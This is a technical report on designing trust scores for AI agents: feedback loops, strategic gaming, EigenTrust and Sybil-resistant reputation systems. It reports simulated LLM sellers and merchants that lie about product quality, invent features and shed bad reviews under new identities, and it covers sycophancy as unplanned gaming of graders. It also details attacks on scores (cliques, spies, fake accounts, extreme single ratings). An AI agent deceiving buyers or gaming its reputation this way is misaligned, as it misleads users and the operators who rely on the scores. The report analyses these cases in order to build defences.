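A grader's leniency may depend on months of scores, not just the current one. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj modelled this in 2022 by letting the data move only a fraction α of the way toward D(θ) in each round. For a single score under plain retraining, this has the same effect as a moving average with step α. This slower response damps oscillation and delays settling, but doesn't change the fixed points.

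Farina and Perdomo let the data depend on past models in any way, even one that never settles into a pattern. A no-regret method ensures that no single model would have had a much lower loss on the data that actually arrived. But this guarantee applies to the models in the order the company used them, so it doesn't carry over to a random mixture of those models next year. If a maker learned in June how to raise its agent's score, the company won't get May's data again by going back to May's model.

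### When several platforms score the same agents

Adhyyan Narang and colleagues showed in 2023 that when platforms' scores affect one another's data, retraining settles if the squares of the platforms' loop strengths add up to less than 1. Three platforms with a loop strength of 0.5 each meet this condition, but four do not. The two marketplaces in the earlier example also fail it, with a sum of about 1.22, which is consistent with the growing error in their scores.

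Farina and Perdomo's theorem does not require this condition. If every platform runs a no-regret method on its own data, the equal-weight mixture of their joint history is stable for each of them, to within the largest per-round regret among the platforms. This means that no platform could have done much better by switching to a single model while the others kept theirs.

This mixture would be hard to use in practice because it consists of combinations of models that were in use at the same time, so competing marketplaces would have to coordinate their random draws. If one marketplace drew its model from week 10 and another from week 40, they might produce data that neither had seen before. There is also no version of the method yet that needs few deployments and handles either several platforms or data that depend on past scores. The follow-up leaves both as open problems.

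### From the measured slope to a rule

A measured slope has a margin of error, so the operator should choose a rule that works for every slope within that margin. If the estimate is −1.4 but the true slope could be −1.6, the step of a moving average should be below 0.77 instead of 0.83. The boundaries at 0.5 in the table are rules of thumb.

| Measured response | Update rule | Cost or condition |
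|---|---|---|
| Slope between −0.5 and 0.5 | Refit on the latest batch, or use a moving average if the grades are noisy | A moving average settles more slowly |
| Slope between 0.5 and 1 | Collect a large batch, then refit fully | Pooling the whole history could take far too long |
| Slope below −0.5 | Moving average with a step near 1/(1 − a), and always below 2/(1 − a) | The fixed point, and any error in it, stays the same |
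| Slope above 1 | Weaken the loop first, for example by hiding scores from graders; otherwise shrink with r greater than the steepest slope minus 1 | Shrinkage pulls all agents toward the default |
| Jump at a cut-off | Replace the cut-off with a gradual change, or use a stable mixture | Under a mixture, an agent's treatment depends on a random draw |
| Many scores that affect one another, with strong feedback | A no-regret method if deployments are cheap, or the follow-up's method if they are expensive | Needs a convex loss, and usually ends in a mixture |
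| Response that depends on past scores, or on other platforms | A no-regret method on each platform | With past scores, the guarantee covers only the data already seen; across platforms, a mixture needs coordinated draws |

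## Work out how the scored agents will respond

An update rule takes the feedback slope as given, but part of the slope comes from people who can change their behaviour. An agent's maker, the person or company that builds and runs it, can see what the score rewards and adjust the agent to score better. The adjustment may improve the agent's work or only its record. Calculations without a named source are elementary ones made for this report.

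### A game between scorer and scored

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant then decides whether to change those features, at a cost, before Jury applies the rule. In their example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could choose pupils by the number of books in their homes. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody will read.

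Contestant chooses the new features x′ that maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of changing x into x′. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2.

Jury can allow for gaming by making the rule stricter. Suppose an operator wants to give unsupervised work to agents that would score at least 0.7 without gaming, and any maker can easily raise its agent's score by up to 0.1. A cut-off of 0.8 then admits the right agents if makers game the score whenever they need to. But an agent at 0.75 is rejected if its maker doesn't, so the rule puts honest makers at a disadvantage.

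The operator also has to know roughly how hard it is for agents to game the score, which is modeled as a cost function. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed cost function was partly wrong. For general cost functions, however, they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small changes would not improve.

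Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence. As Hardt and colleagues point out, the rule may leak, and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions.

### Cheap changes make a strong loop

Many scores have no cut-off, so makers gain a little from every small change. Let θ be the weight that the scoring model puts on a feature x. If the cost of a change grows with its square, the maker chooses x′ to maximize

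θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε).

The slope of this expression is θ − (x′ − x)/ε, which is zero at

x′ = x + εθ.

Perdomo and colleagues used this response in their credit-scoring simulation, with a minus sign because borrowers want a low predicted risk. A change of one unit costs 1/(2ε), so a larger ε means a lower cost. The same ε is the sensitivity in the convergence theorem, because switching from model θ to θ′ moves the feature by ε‖θ − θ′‖. Halving the cost of manipulation therefore doubles the loop strength.

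In a system with one trust score, the score can take the place of θ. Suppose an agent's share of the work is proportional to its score s, and its maker is paid for each result that the graders accept. Raising the recorded pass rate by one unit is worth s to the maker, so the maker raises it by εs. If the agent's true quality is 0.3, ε is 0.3, and the maker games the record without improving the agent, the score settles at 0.429. Starting from 0, it comes within 0.01 of that value in four weeks. If gaming costs half as much, ε doubles to 0.6, and the score settles at 0.75 and takes nine weeks to come as close.

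This maker looks only at the current week. A maker who also counted the extra work that a higher score brings later would game the score more.

### The convergence condition ignores the kind of response

If an agent has a true quality of 0.6 before its maker responds, and ε = 0.3, the recorded pass rate is 0.6 + 0.3s. This is the same as with the lenient graders, so the score settles at 0.857. If the maker raised the pass rate by testing the agent and fixing its faults, 0.857 is the agent's real quality. But the weekly scores would be identical if the maker had only taught it to format answers in a way that graders like, and it still got 60% of its tasks right.

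The loop strength ρ limits how much the data respond to the score, but it doesn't show whether the work gets better. The table compares several responses by the same maker. When the maker both improves the work and games the score, each activity has its own quadratic cost, and the two values of ε add up to the loop strength.

| Maker's response | Loop strength | Settled score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
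| Improvement only (ε = 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Gaming only (ε = 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.857 | 0.600 |
| Improvement (0.1) and gaming (0.2) | 0.3 | 0.857 | 0.686 |
| The same, with an expected fine of 0.5 per unit of gaming | 0.3 | 0.714 | 0.671 |
| Gaming only (0.2), because improvement has become too costly | 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.600 |

The last two rows show why an operator shouldn't aim for a low ρ for its own sake. The fine reduces gaming from 0.2s to 0.2(s − 0.5), which leaves the slope unchanged but cuts the distortion from 0.171 to 0.043. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as the tool that earlier models left out. In the last row, the operator has made improvement harder, perhaps by no longer telling makers which tasks their agents failed. The loop is weaker and settles faster, but the agent is worse and its score is still 0.15 too high.

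Work on strategic classification usually assumes that gaming changes a person's features but not the outcome. A borrower who would have defaulted still defaults after gaming a credit score, and the bank finds out. Under that assumption, Perdomo and colleagues prove that when ρ is below 1, retraining reaches a model whose loss is close to that of the best rule the bank could have published. But the outcome for a trust score is usually a grade, which makers can also game, so a low loss means only that the score predicts the grades well.

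### Which features to reward

The operator can influence how agents respond by choosing what the score measures. Some features come from verified work, such as the pass rate in independent audits. Others are signals that agents can improve with little effort, such as ordinary grades, star ratings or their descriptions of their own skills.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan work out when a scoring rule can lead people to put their effort where the evaluator wants it. For example, a maker might have ten hours to spend on an agent. An hour of testing raises the agent's ordinary and audited pass rates by one point each, while an hour of polishing its answers raises only the ordinary pass rate, by two points.

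If the score uses only the ordinary pass rate, the maker spends all ten hours on polishing, however much weight that rate has. If the score also includes the audited rate, an hour of testing adds the sum of the two weights to the score, while an hour of polishing adds twice the ordinary rate's weight. So the maker switches to testing once the audited rate has more weight than the ordinary rate.

In practice, makers may not know the weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who only partly know the rule, and shows that good rules can be hard to compute even when people know them fully.

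Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a formal test for improvement. They compare the average true outcome after people respond to a rule with the average before:

I(f) = E[outcome after the response] − E[outcome before].

The rule f encourages improvement if I(f) is above 0 and gaming otherwise. For a trust score, the outcome is true quality. By this test, the mixed response in the third row of the table counts as improvement because quality rises from 0.6 to 0.686, even though two-thirds of the rise in the score comes from gaming. An operator therefore needs to know the distortion as well as the improvement.

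Rewarding a behaviour that is correlated with skill improves skill only if the behaviour causes it. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The policy raises applicants' skill if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers are simply more likely to contribute, it only increases contributions. The company's existing records could show the same correlation in both cases.

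A signal that doesn't cause quality can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to produce it is to do better work. For example, a test report doesn't improve code by itself. But if the easiest way to write a convincing report is to run the tests, and the maker fixes the faults they reveal, rewarding reports improves the code. The incentive disappears once a model can write an equally convincing report without running anything.

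Miller and colleagues prove that an operator can't avoid these causal questions, because any method that reliably found rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover which features cause the outcome. They compare improvement to the effect of a medical treatment, which suggests that the operator could test a new scoring rule directly by applying it to a random half of the agents for several months, then auditing both halves.

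### Sellers in a simulated market

Strategic classification assumes that people choose the response that pays best. LLM agents don't always do so, as two simulated markets show.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. All of them ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. A good product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, while a poor one costs $2 and sells for $3. Buyers learn the quality only after paying, then rate the seller. Selling a good product honestly earns $4, but selling a poor product as a good one earns $6.

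The researchers asked every seller in every round about five ways to exploit the rating system. All of them chose to sell poor products in the final round. However, the researchers had told them to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputation, and gave them only two answers to choose from. The result therefore shows what GPT-4o chooses when honesty has no future value, and is weaker evidence that the sellers had planned this themselves.

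The other answers varied more. On average, 63.4% would take a new identity to escape bad reviews, 43.4% would sell poor products at the start, before buyers knew them, 23.2% would cut prices to build a reputation quickly, possibly to exploit it later, and 16.2% would cheat during the delay before bad ratings appeared.

In a second version of the market, sellers could stake money on their claims. A seller who advertised a good product could put up $8, and a buyer who received a poor one could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If p is the chance of a challenge, a seller who stakes money on a lie earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. Honest sellers earn more than that when p is above 1/4.

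Sellers passed off poor products as good in 13% of sales without stakes (about 46 of 357 per run) and 3% with stakes (14 of 462). With stakes, sellers' total profit per run rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485.

These results are weak evidence of how well reputation works when ratings affect sales, because buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all. Bad ratings therefore didn't reduce sales, although the sellers' instructions suggested that better ratings might attract more buyers. A seller interested only in profit would have lied about every product, so GPT-4o was more honest than the incentives required.

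The fall in cheating is also larger than the incentives can explain. Staking was optional, so sellers could have kept lying without a stake and lost nothing. The description of the stakes in the instructions may have made the sellers more honest.

The effect also depended on what else sellers read. Stakes reduced false sales from 9.6 to 1.0 per run after a message about unpaid debts, and from 7.4 to 0 after one about rising fees. After a message about rivals cutting prices, stakes reduced them only from 9.8 to 8.0, a difference well within the variation between runs.

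### A penalty that agents notice

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which reputation did affect sales. LLM merchants wrote product listings and could invent attractive features. Although they were told to be honest, between 63% and 80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false, depending on the model. LLM buyers preferred the padded listings to honest ones in at least 80% of choices.

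The platform in this market cannot check the claims. It sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowers a merchant's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ forgives about as many complaints as an honest merchant would get by mistake. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants, because buyers check their claims less carefully. The researchers had to assume how quickly that scrutiny falls.

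Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a strong penalty proportional to complaints. A careful liar can stay just below the allowance, but in the simulations the resulting harm was small unless true complaints were almost as rare as mistaken ones.

The penalty protected buyers by sending less business to liars, but on its own it barely changed how much the merchants lied. A short note shown after each fall in reputation did change their behaviour. It told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, without mentioning honesty. When the lesson stayed in memory, the share of false claims fell by about 0.6 in Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, and by 0.17 and 0.34 in two smaller commercial models. A generic note shown at the same moments had almost no effect.

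Without that memory, merchants became more honest while their reputation was falling and started lying again once it recovered. This oscillation comes from the agents' behaviour, so it can occur even with a well-chosen update rule. The data therefore depend on both the score's current value and whether it has recently fallen.

The operator of a real marketplace can't easily copy this remedy, because each maker writes its own agent's prompt. A maker who notices falling sales could add a note about honesty, or just as easily one about avoiding complaints. An operator should measure how agents respond to a penalty, because they may not respond even when the costs suggest they would.

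### Gaming that nobody planned

Agents can also learn to game a score without their developers intending it. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Developers do not train for it directly, but it arises when they train models to give answers that people prefer.

A maker who trains an agent on marketplace grades might likewise unintentionally teach it to please graders. In the cost model, such gaming adds almost nothing to the maker's costs, because it is a by-product of training the maker would have done anyway.

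### One name, many possible agents

Hu and colleagues also object, more basically, that reputation cannot work for LLM agents because it requires a lasting identity that sanctions can reach. They list eight conditions. For reputation to predict behavior, the same party must persist, meet others repeatedly and behave much as it did before, and others must be able to observe what it does. For reputation to punish, a bad reputation must hurt, people must remember it, others must learn from it, and a new identity must be hard to get. Humans roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body that lasts.

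An LLM agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools, a memory and the code that connects them. Its maker can replace any of these parts without changing the agent's name or score. ERC-8004, the public standard for registering agents, ties an agent's identity to a blockchain wallet, so the owner can put a different agent behind the same wallet. Companies that host models also update them without notice, so even the maker may not know the agent has changed.

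Suppose an agent has passed 90 of 100 tasks, and its maker then switches to a cheaper model with a true quality of 0.6. If the agent passes 12 of the next 20 tasks, a Beta score computed from the whole record is still 103/122, or 0.84. A maker could do this deliberately, using an expensive model until the agent has a good reputation and then switching to a cheap one.

Low scores are hard to use as punishment. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so it learns nothing from a bad rating unless something records the lesson, and the maker can erase that record. An agent with a ruined reputation can also reappear under a new name within seconds. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that when new names are free, a market can do no better than to treat every newcomer worse at first. Free names also make it easy to create fake raters.

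This objection is stronger against using a trust score to deter bad work than against using it to predict an agent's work. Prediction requires only that the agent's configuration stay the same long enough to test. For deterrence, a low score has to harm whoever controls the configuration, usually the maker. A company that loses sales has a reason to fix its agent, whether or not the agent can feel the loss. Hu and colleagues accept that identifiable operators can bear the consequences today, but they expect this to become harder as agents delegate to other agents, and impossible for agents that run without an owner.

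In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a loss of reputation produced lasting restraint in LLM merchants, but only when the simulation preserved their memory of the loss.

### Versions, resets and deposits

One reply is to attach the score to a version of the agent instead of its name. The system records a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, prompt and tools, and any change to them triggers a new evaluation and resets the score. Hu and colleagues recommend this, but they note that nobody has settled how fine-grained the fingerprint should be. An agent's memory changes with every task, so including it would reset the score constantly. If memory is left out, a change in it can alter the agent's behaviour without a reset.

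A reset would have revealed the switch to the cheaper model. Starting from the default of 1/2, the agent would have scored 13/22, or 0.59, after the same 20 tasks. But a full reset also erases the record of an agent that has just improved, so its maker may put off a useful update for fear of losing work. As a compromise, the system could count the old record as only ten tasks, nine of them passes. The score after the same 20 tasks would then be 22/32, or 0.69.

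Resets can also help bad agents. If an agent's score is 0.2 and a reset returns it to 0.5, its maker can gain 0.3 by changing one word of the prompt. A rule that resets can lower a score but never raise it would prevent this. An agent that had improved would then need another way to prove it, such as doing well on the small share of tasks that a router assigns at random.

Deposits work even if an agent has no lasting identity or no reason to protect its reputation, as in its last transaction. When sellers in Lei and colleagues' simulated market could stake money, quality did not decline towards the end. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation, not reputation. *AgentReputation* proposes combining deposits and reputation, with higher deposits for newcomers and stricter checks after a violation, but has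 not tested the design.

The main difficulty is the size of the deposit. To deter cheating, it must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. If an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating on a job and audits catch one case in ten, the deposit must be more than $10,000. Each job also needs its own deposit, because a maker can run many copies of an agent at once. A single $10,000 deposit shared by 100 simultaneous jobs puts only $100 at risk on each. Few small makers could afford this, however good their agents are.

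## When agents' ratings and votes are weighted by their own trust

Deposits and resets act on the agent being scored, but an agent can also gain through the agents that rate it. Many systems, including DRF, let agents rate one another or vote on answers, and give more weight to ratings and votes from agents with high trust scores. An agent's score then depends on its raters' scores, which depend on their own raters' scores. Calculations without a cited source are this report's own.

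Some systems don't need this weighting. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* points out that when a program checks a result, the record is equally good evidence whichever agent passes it on. The rater's trust matters for claims that nobody can verify, such as subjective ratings or reports from another organisation.

### EigenTrust

EigenTrust is the best-known method for weighting raters by trust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) for file-sharing networks, where some members uploaded fake files. Each member rates the others based on its own downloads. The same method works for agents that buy services from each other.

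Suppose an agent has had 8 good and 2 bad results from agent B, 3 good and 1 bad from C, and 1 good and 4 bad from D. It subtracts bad from good, which gives 6, 2 and −3, and replaces the negative number with 0. It then divides each number by their total, 8, to get ratings of 0.75 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D, the same rating it gives an agent it has never met. B's success rate of 0.80 is close to C's 0.75, but B's rating is three times as high because B has done more work.

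Let C be the matrix of these ratings, with one row for each rater, and let C′ be its transpose, which has one row for each agent rated. Let p divide one unit of trust among a few agents that the operator trusts in advance. The list of trust scores, t, then satisfies

t = (1 − α)C′t + αp,

where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. Each agent's trust is the sum of the ratings it receives, weighted by the raters' own trust and multiplied by 1 − α. Pre-trusted agents also receive a share of α.

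We can also picture t using a walker who moves from agent to agent. At each step, the walker follows one of the current agent's ratings with probability 1 − α, and otherwise jumps to a pre-trusted agent. An agent's trust is the share of time the walker spends at that agent. These shares add up to 1, so the average trust among twenty agents is 0.05. They rank the agents but do not estimate their true quality.

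### Why the calculation always converges

To compute t, the operator starts from any division of trust and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the formula. Each rater's ratings sum to 1, so multiplying by C′ can redistribute or cancel the differences between two starting points, but can't increase the sum of their absolute values. The factor 1 − α then shrinks that sum, and adding αp to both doesn't change it.

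Each round therefore multiplies the total difference between any two sets of scores by at most 1 − α. If α is above 0, there is exactly one fixed point, and the calculation converges to it from any starting point. The total difference starts at no more than 2, so it falls below 0.01 within 33 rounds at α = 0.15 and within 8 at α = 0.5. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulated network of 1,000 members, the calculation took fewer than ten rounds.

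The guarantee covers one fixed set of ratings, but in a working system the scores determine who gets work, and so who gets rated. Suppose a change of one unit in the trust scores changes each agent's ratings by at most L in total. The next scores then change by at most (1 − α)L/α, so the weekly loop is certain to settle only if L is below α/(1 − α). That limit is about 0.18 at α = 0.15 and 1 at α = 0.5.

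Kamvar and colleagues simulated the weekly loop with 20 honest members. When everyone downloaded from the most trusted member available, one member kept accumulating trust, and which member it was changed from run to run. When they chose members with odds proportional to trust, the busiest member supplied only 8% of downloads. But the run was short, and in the urn model proportional choice can also end in arbitrary shares.

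### How a clique keeps the trust it receives

A clique is a group of agents that rate only each other. Suppose honest agents give a fraction δ of their trust to a clique, perhaps because its members did some good work, and all the pre-trusted agents are honest. If x is the clique's total trust, then

x = (1 − α)(x + δ(1 − x)),

because the clique keeps all the trust its own members pass on and receives a share δ of what honest agents pass on. Solving for x gives

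x = (1 − α)δ / (1 − (1 − α)(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.15, the clique ends up with 22% of all trust. If its members had passed their trust back to honest agents, they would hold only 4%. The clique's share is larger because the walker can leave it only by jumping, so each visit lasts 1/α steps on average, or about 6.7.

A larger α reduces the clique's final share of trust, from 100% at α = 0 to 5% at α = 0.5. But at α = 0.5 the pre-trusted agents receive half of all trust directly, regardless of how good their work is. If there are three of them and one secretly belongs to the clique, the clique's share rises from 5% to 37%.

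The calculation converges in all these cases with α above 0, so convergence doesn't show whether a clique has captured the scores. Restarting from different scores, a useful test for the S-shaped curve, would not reveal the problem at α = 0.15, because the clique's 22% is the unique fixed point.

In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, pre-trusted members limited the influence of cliques. When attackers made up 40% of a network, trust scores cut the share of downloads that were fake from about 87% to about 10%. Without pre-trusted members, forming a clique greatly raised the attackers' scores.

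A more effective attack used "spies", who supplied genuine files, earned trust, and then gave all their ratings to colleagues who supplied fakes. To get 5,000 fake downloads past the system, the attackers had to make about 400 genuine uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker mixed real and fake files. Spies succeed because EigenTrust assumes that members who do good work also rate honestly. With AI agents, this assumption can fail without any dishonesty, because an agent that writes good code may be a poor judge of other agents' code. Separate scores for an agent's work and its ratings would avoid treating the two skills as one.

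### Grading by agreement with the majority

When agents vote on answers and nobody knows the right one, a system may treat the weighted majority as correct and score each agent by how often it agrees with that majority. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions and make errors independently. Agent A is right 60% of the time and has a weight of 0.6. B and C are each right 90% of the time and have a weight of 0.2.

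A outweighs B and C together, so the group always accepts A's answer and is right only 60% of the time. A scores 1.0 even though it is the least accurate agent. B agrees with A when both are right or both are wrong, so B scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and so does C.

What happens next depends on how the system turns scores into weights. If weight is proportional to the score, A's weight falls to 1/(1 + 0.58 + 0.58), or 0.46, so from then on any two agents form a majority, and B and C can outvote A. The group is right about 92% of the time, and the scores become 0.67 for A and 0.91 for B and C.

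If each agent's weight is proportional to the square of its score, A's weight is 1/(1 + 0.34 + 0.34), or 0.60. A keeps its majority and keeps scoring 1.0, so the error is permanent. Both rules reach the good outcome when the agents start with equal weights, so under the squared rule the starting weights determine whether the group ends up following its best agents or its worst.

A designer might square the scores to favour the best agents, but in this example, raising them to any power above about 1.27 makes the error permanent. If ten good agents opposed A instead of two, the power would have to exceed 4.2, so a single agent has more trouble keeping control of a large group.

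Equal starting weights don't help when agents make the same mistakes. Suppose A is replaced with three copies of one model, each right 60% of the time and always giving the same answer, and all five agents start with a weight of 0.2. The copies together hold 0.6 of the weight, so each scores 1.0 while B and C score 0.58. Even if weight is only proportional to score, the copies' combined weight rises to 0.72. MiniRep limits the influence of agents that share a model.

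Leaving out an agent's own vote when grading it is an easy partial remedy. Under the squared rule with ties ignored, A's score would fall to 0.60 and its weight to 0.35, so B and C could outvote it. This does nothing against the three copies, because each copy still has two others voting with it.

### A protocol that grades votes this way

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a protocol in which AI agents vote on what to admit to a shared knowledge base. Each agent has a Beta score that counts votes on the winning side as successes and votes on the losing side as failures. The agent's voting weight blends this score with an EigenTrust score and is kept between a minimum and a maximum.

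Johnson argues that honest agents will come to outrank malicious ones, but acknowledges that the argument is circular because it assumes honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. It shows that the system can keep an honest majority, not that it can create one. A malicious minority that starts with enough trust could prevent one from forming, as agent A does under the squared rule.

Johnson simulated 100 agents, including honest, lazy, malicious and sycophantic ones, and ran each setting 30 times. With 40 honest agents, 82.6% of the items that the protocol accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under unweighted majority voting. With 25 honest agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Weighting by reputation can therefore help even when honest agents are a minority, at least when the other agents' errors aren't all in the same direction. The protocol starts every agent with the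 same Beta score, which is the favourable case in the three-agent example.

Hiding votes until everyone had voted mattered more than weighting them by reputation. Without hidden votes, sycophantic agents copied the voter with the highest reputation, and the share of good items among those accepted fell by 8.2 percentage points with 40 honest agents. Removing reputation weights lowered it by 3.2 points. With 25 honest agents, the share fell by 8.6 points without hidden votes and 6.9 points without reputation weights.

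The protocol can also correct old mistakes. If a later dispute removes an accepted item, everyone who approved it loses a lot of reputation. A new panel decides the dispute, but the same system weights its members' votes, so a group that controls the scores could win disputes too. Independent audits would provide an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's voting weight.

### Why anonymous scores can't stop fake identities

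Cliques are easy to form when one party can open many accounts that look like independent agents, called Sybil identities. A reputation function is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by creating extra identities. It is symmetric if, as Traupman puts it, reputations stay the same when someone relabels the accounts, so the score depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the raters are. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof.

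An attacker can exploit a symmetric trust function by creating a fake account for every account in the network and reproducing the original accounts' ratings among the fakes. The network then has two identical halves, and swapping them leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric function must give each copy the same score as its original. The attacker now owns an account that scores as high as the best honest agent, without having done any work.

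EigenTrust is symmetric if p gives every account an equal share. If 100 honest agents give 5% of their trust to a clique and α = 0.15, a clique of 100 accounts holds 61% of all trust, and a clique of 900 holds 92%. When p covers only honest, pre-trusted agents, the clique holds 22% however many accounts it has.

Even then, EigenTrust limits the gain from fake identities without removing it. Johnson writes that the version with pre-trusted agents is Sybil-proof, but the clique calculation gives a counterexample. If an agent receives 5% of honest agents' trust and rates only honest agents, its score is 4%. If it opens one fake account and the two rate only each other, its score rises to 12%, and the fake account gets another 10%.

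A small detail, such as where an agent's trust goes when it has rated nobody favourably, can bring the symmetry back. In EigenTrust, the agent passes its trust to the pre-trusted agents, but in Johnson's version it spreads its trust evenly over all accounts. Suppose ten of 100 honest agents have rated nobody favourably and together hold a tenth of the honest agents' trust, and an attacker opens 900 accounts. The attacker's accounts receive 9% of the honest agents' trust by default, and by the clique formula they end up with 34% of all trust at α = 0.15. Johnson's protocol limits the damage by holding newcomers at the minimum voting weight until they have a record, but thousands of newcomers at that weight could still outvote established agents.

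The impossibility result does not rule out asymmetric functions, which compute trust from the viewpoint of a particular agent. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which functions based on paths or flows through the network are Sybil-proof. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) builds on that work with stronger requirements for networks whose members do work for one another. The drawback of an asymmetric function is that it gives no single public score, because two clients can correctly trust the same agent to different degrees.

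### The ERC-8004 registries

The ERC-8004 standard lets anyone except an agent's owner and operators post feedback about it. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files the records linked to, and traced transaction fees and payments.

To find suspected Sybil reviewers, they looked up which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They grouped reviewers whose money traced back to the same source, even across blockchains.

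| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of payment or a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers suspected of being Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once suspects' records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

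A shared source of funds doesn't prove that reviewers belong to one group, because a platform that pays its users' first transaction fees could make unrelated people look connected. But in the largest groups, reviewers moved through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

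On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that the usual payment system for agents relies on, so missing documentation doesn't explain the lack of evidence either.

Among agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, the suspected reviewers' feedback had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 points on Base.

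The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and feedback can be almost any number. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker posts a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 prevents this, but most agents are still exposed because they have so few ratings. Among ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, one extra rating of 100 raises the median agent to 90 on each blockchain. On Base, adding that rating costs $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

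Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether clients act on these scores, so their study shows how easily someone could corrupt the records but not how strong the feedback loop is. The standard includes a warning against averaging everyone's feedback, and other services are expected to score the reviewers. Those services would weight ratings by trust, and on Base they would start from data in which suspected Sybils wrote 92.6% of the feedback.

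They recommend that each type of rating have a fixed scale and that the registry distinguish working agents from placeholders. The registry should use a median or trimmed average, limit how much any reviewer can contribute, and tie feedback to a payment or task that others can verify. They also want the cost of influence to rise with the money at stake, and a limit for each group of accounts funded from the same source. That limit would also stop owners from rating their own agents through a second account.

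A median alone would currently offer little protection. The average rated agent on Base has about four records, so someone could control its median with five fake ratings for less than two cents.

### Choosing a defence

Pre-trusted raters are the simplest defence for a company that runs its own agents, since it can appoint raters whose judgment it has already checked. They need continued checking, because the formula gives them extra trust however they behave. On an open marketplace, it is harder to decide who should appoint them, and a newcomer cannot earn a score until a trusted agent tries it. Kamvar and colleagues therefore sent 10% of requests to members with no trust. They note that an attacker can flood this pool with new accounts, using each once and then discarding it, which also crowds out honest newcomers. A router that gives a random share of tasks to untried agents has the same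 weakness if accounts are free.

Flow limits give each link between agents a limited capacity to carry trust, and trust can pass only along links with capacity to spare. If honest agents have two links into a group of attackers, each with a capacity of 10, at most 20 units can flow into the group at once. Increasing the capacity of links among the attackers' own accounts doesn't raise that limit.

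*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, applies this idea to votes. With high probability, their system counts no more fake votes than there are links from honest users to attackers. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a protocol that limits the harm to each user. The worst-case harm per user doesn't depend on how many users there are, so adding accounts doesn't raise it.

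*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reserves capacity along a path from buyer to seller before each payment between AI agents. Good or neutral feedback from the buyer releases the capacity, while bad feedback uses it up permanently. The money that honest buyers have at risk therefore never exceeds the capacity they extended to attackers, and it stayed within that limit in tests with up to 10,000 Sybil accounts.

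Attackers can also pose as buyers and leave unfair complaints to use up honest agents' capacity. AgentValve limits this by making attackers pay honest sellers first and by capping the number of links in a path. With a cap of five links, each dollar attackers pay can destroy at most four dollars of capacity.

The system still depends on starting agents that its designers assume are honest. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21. That is affordable for large jobs, but not for an agent like the median one on Base, which had earned only $0.70 in total.

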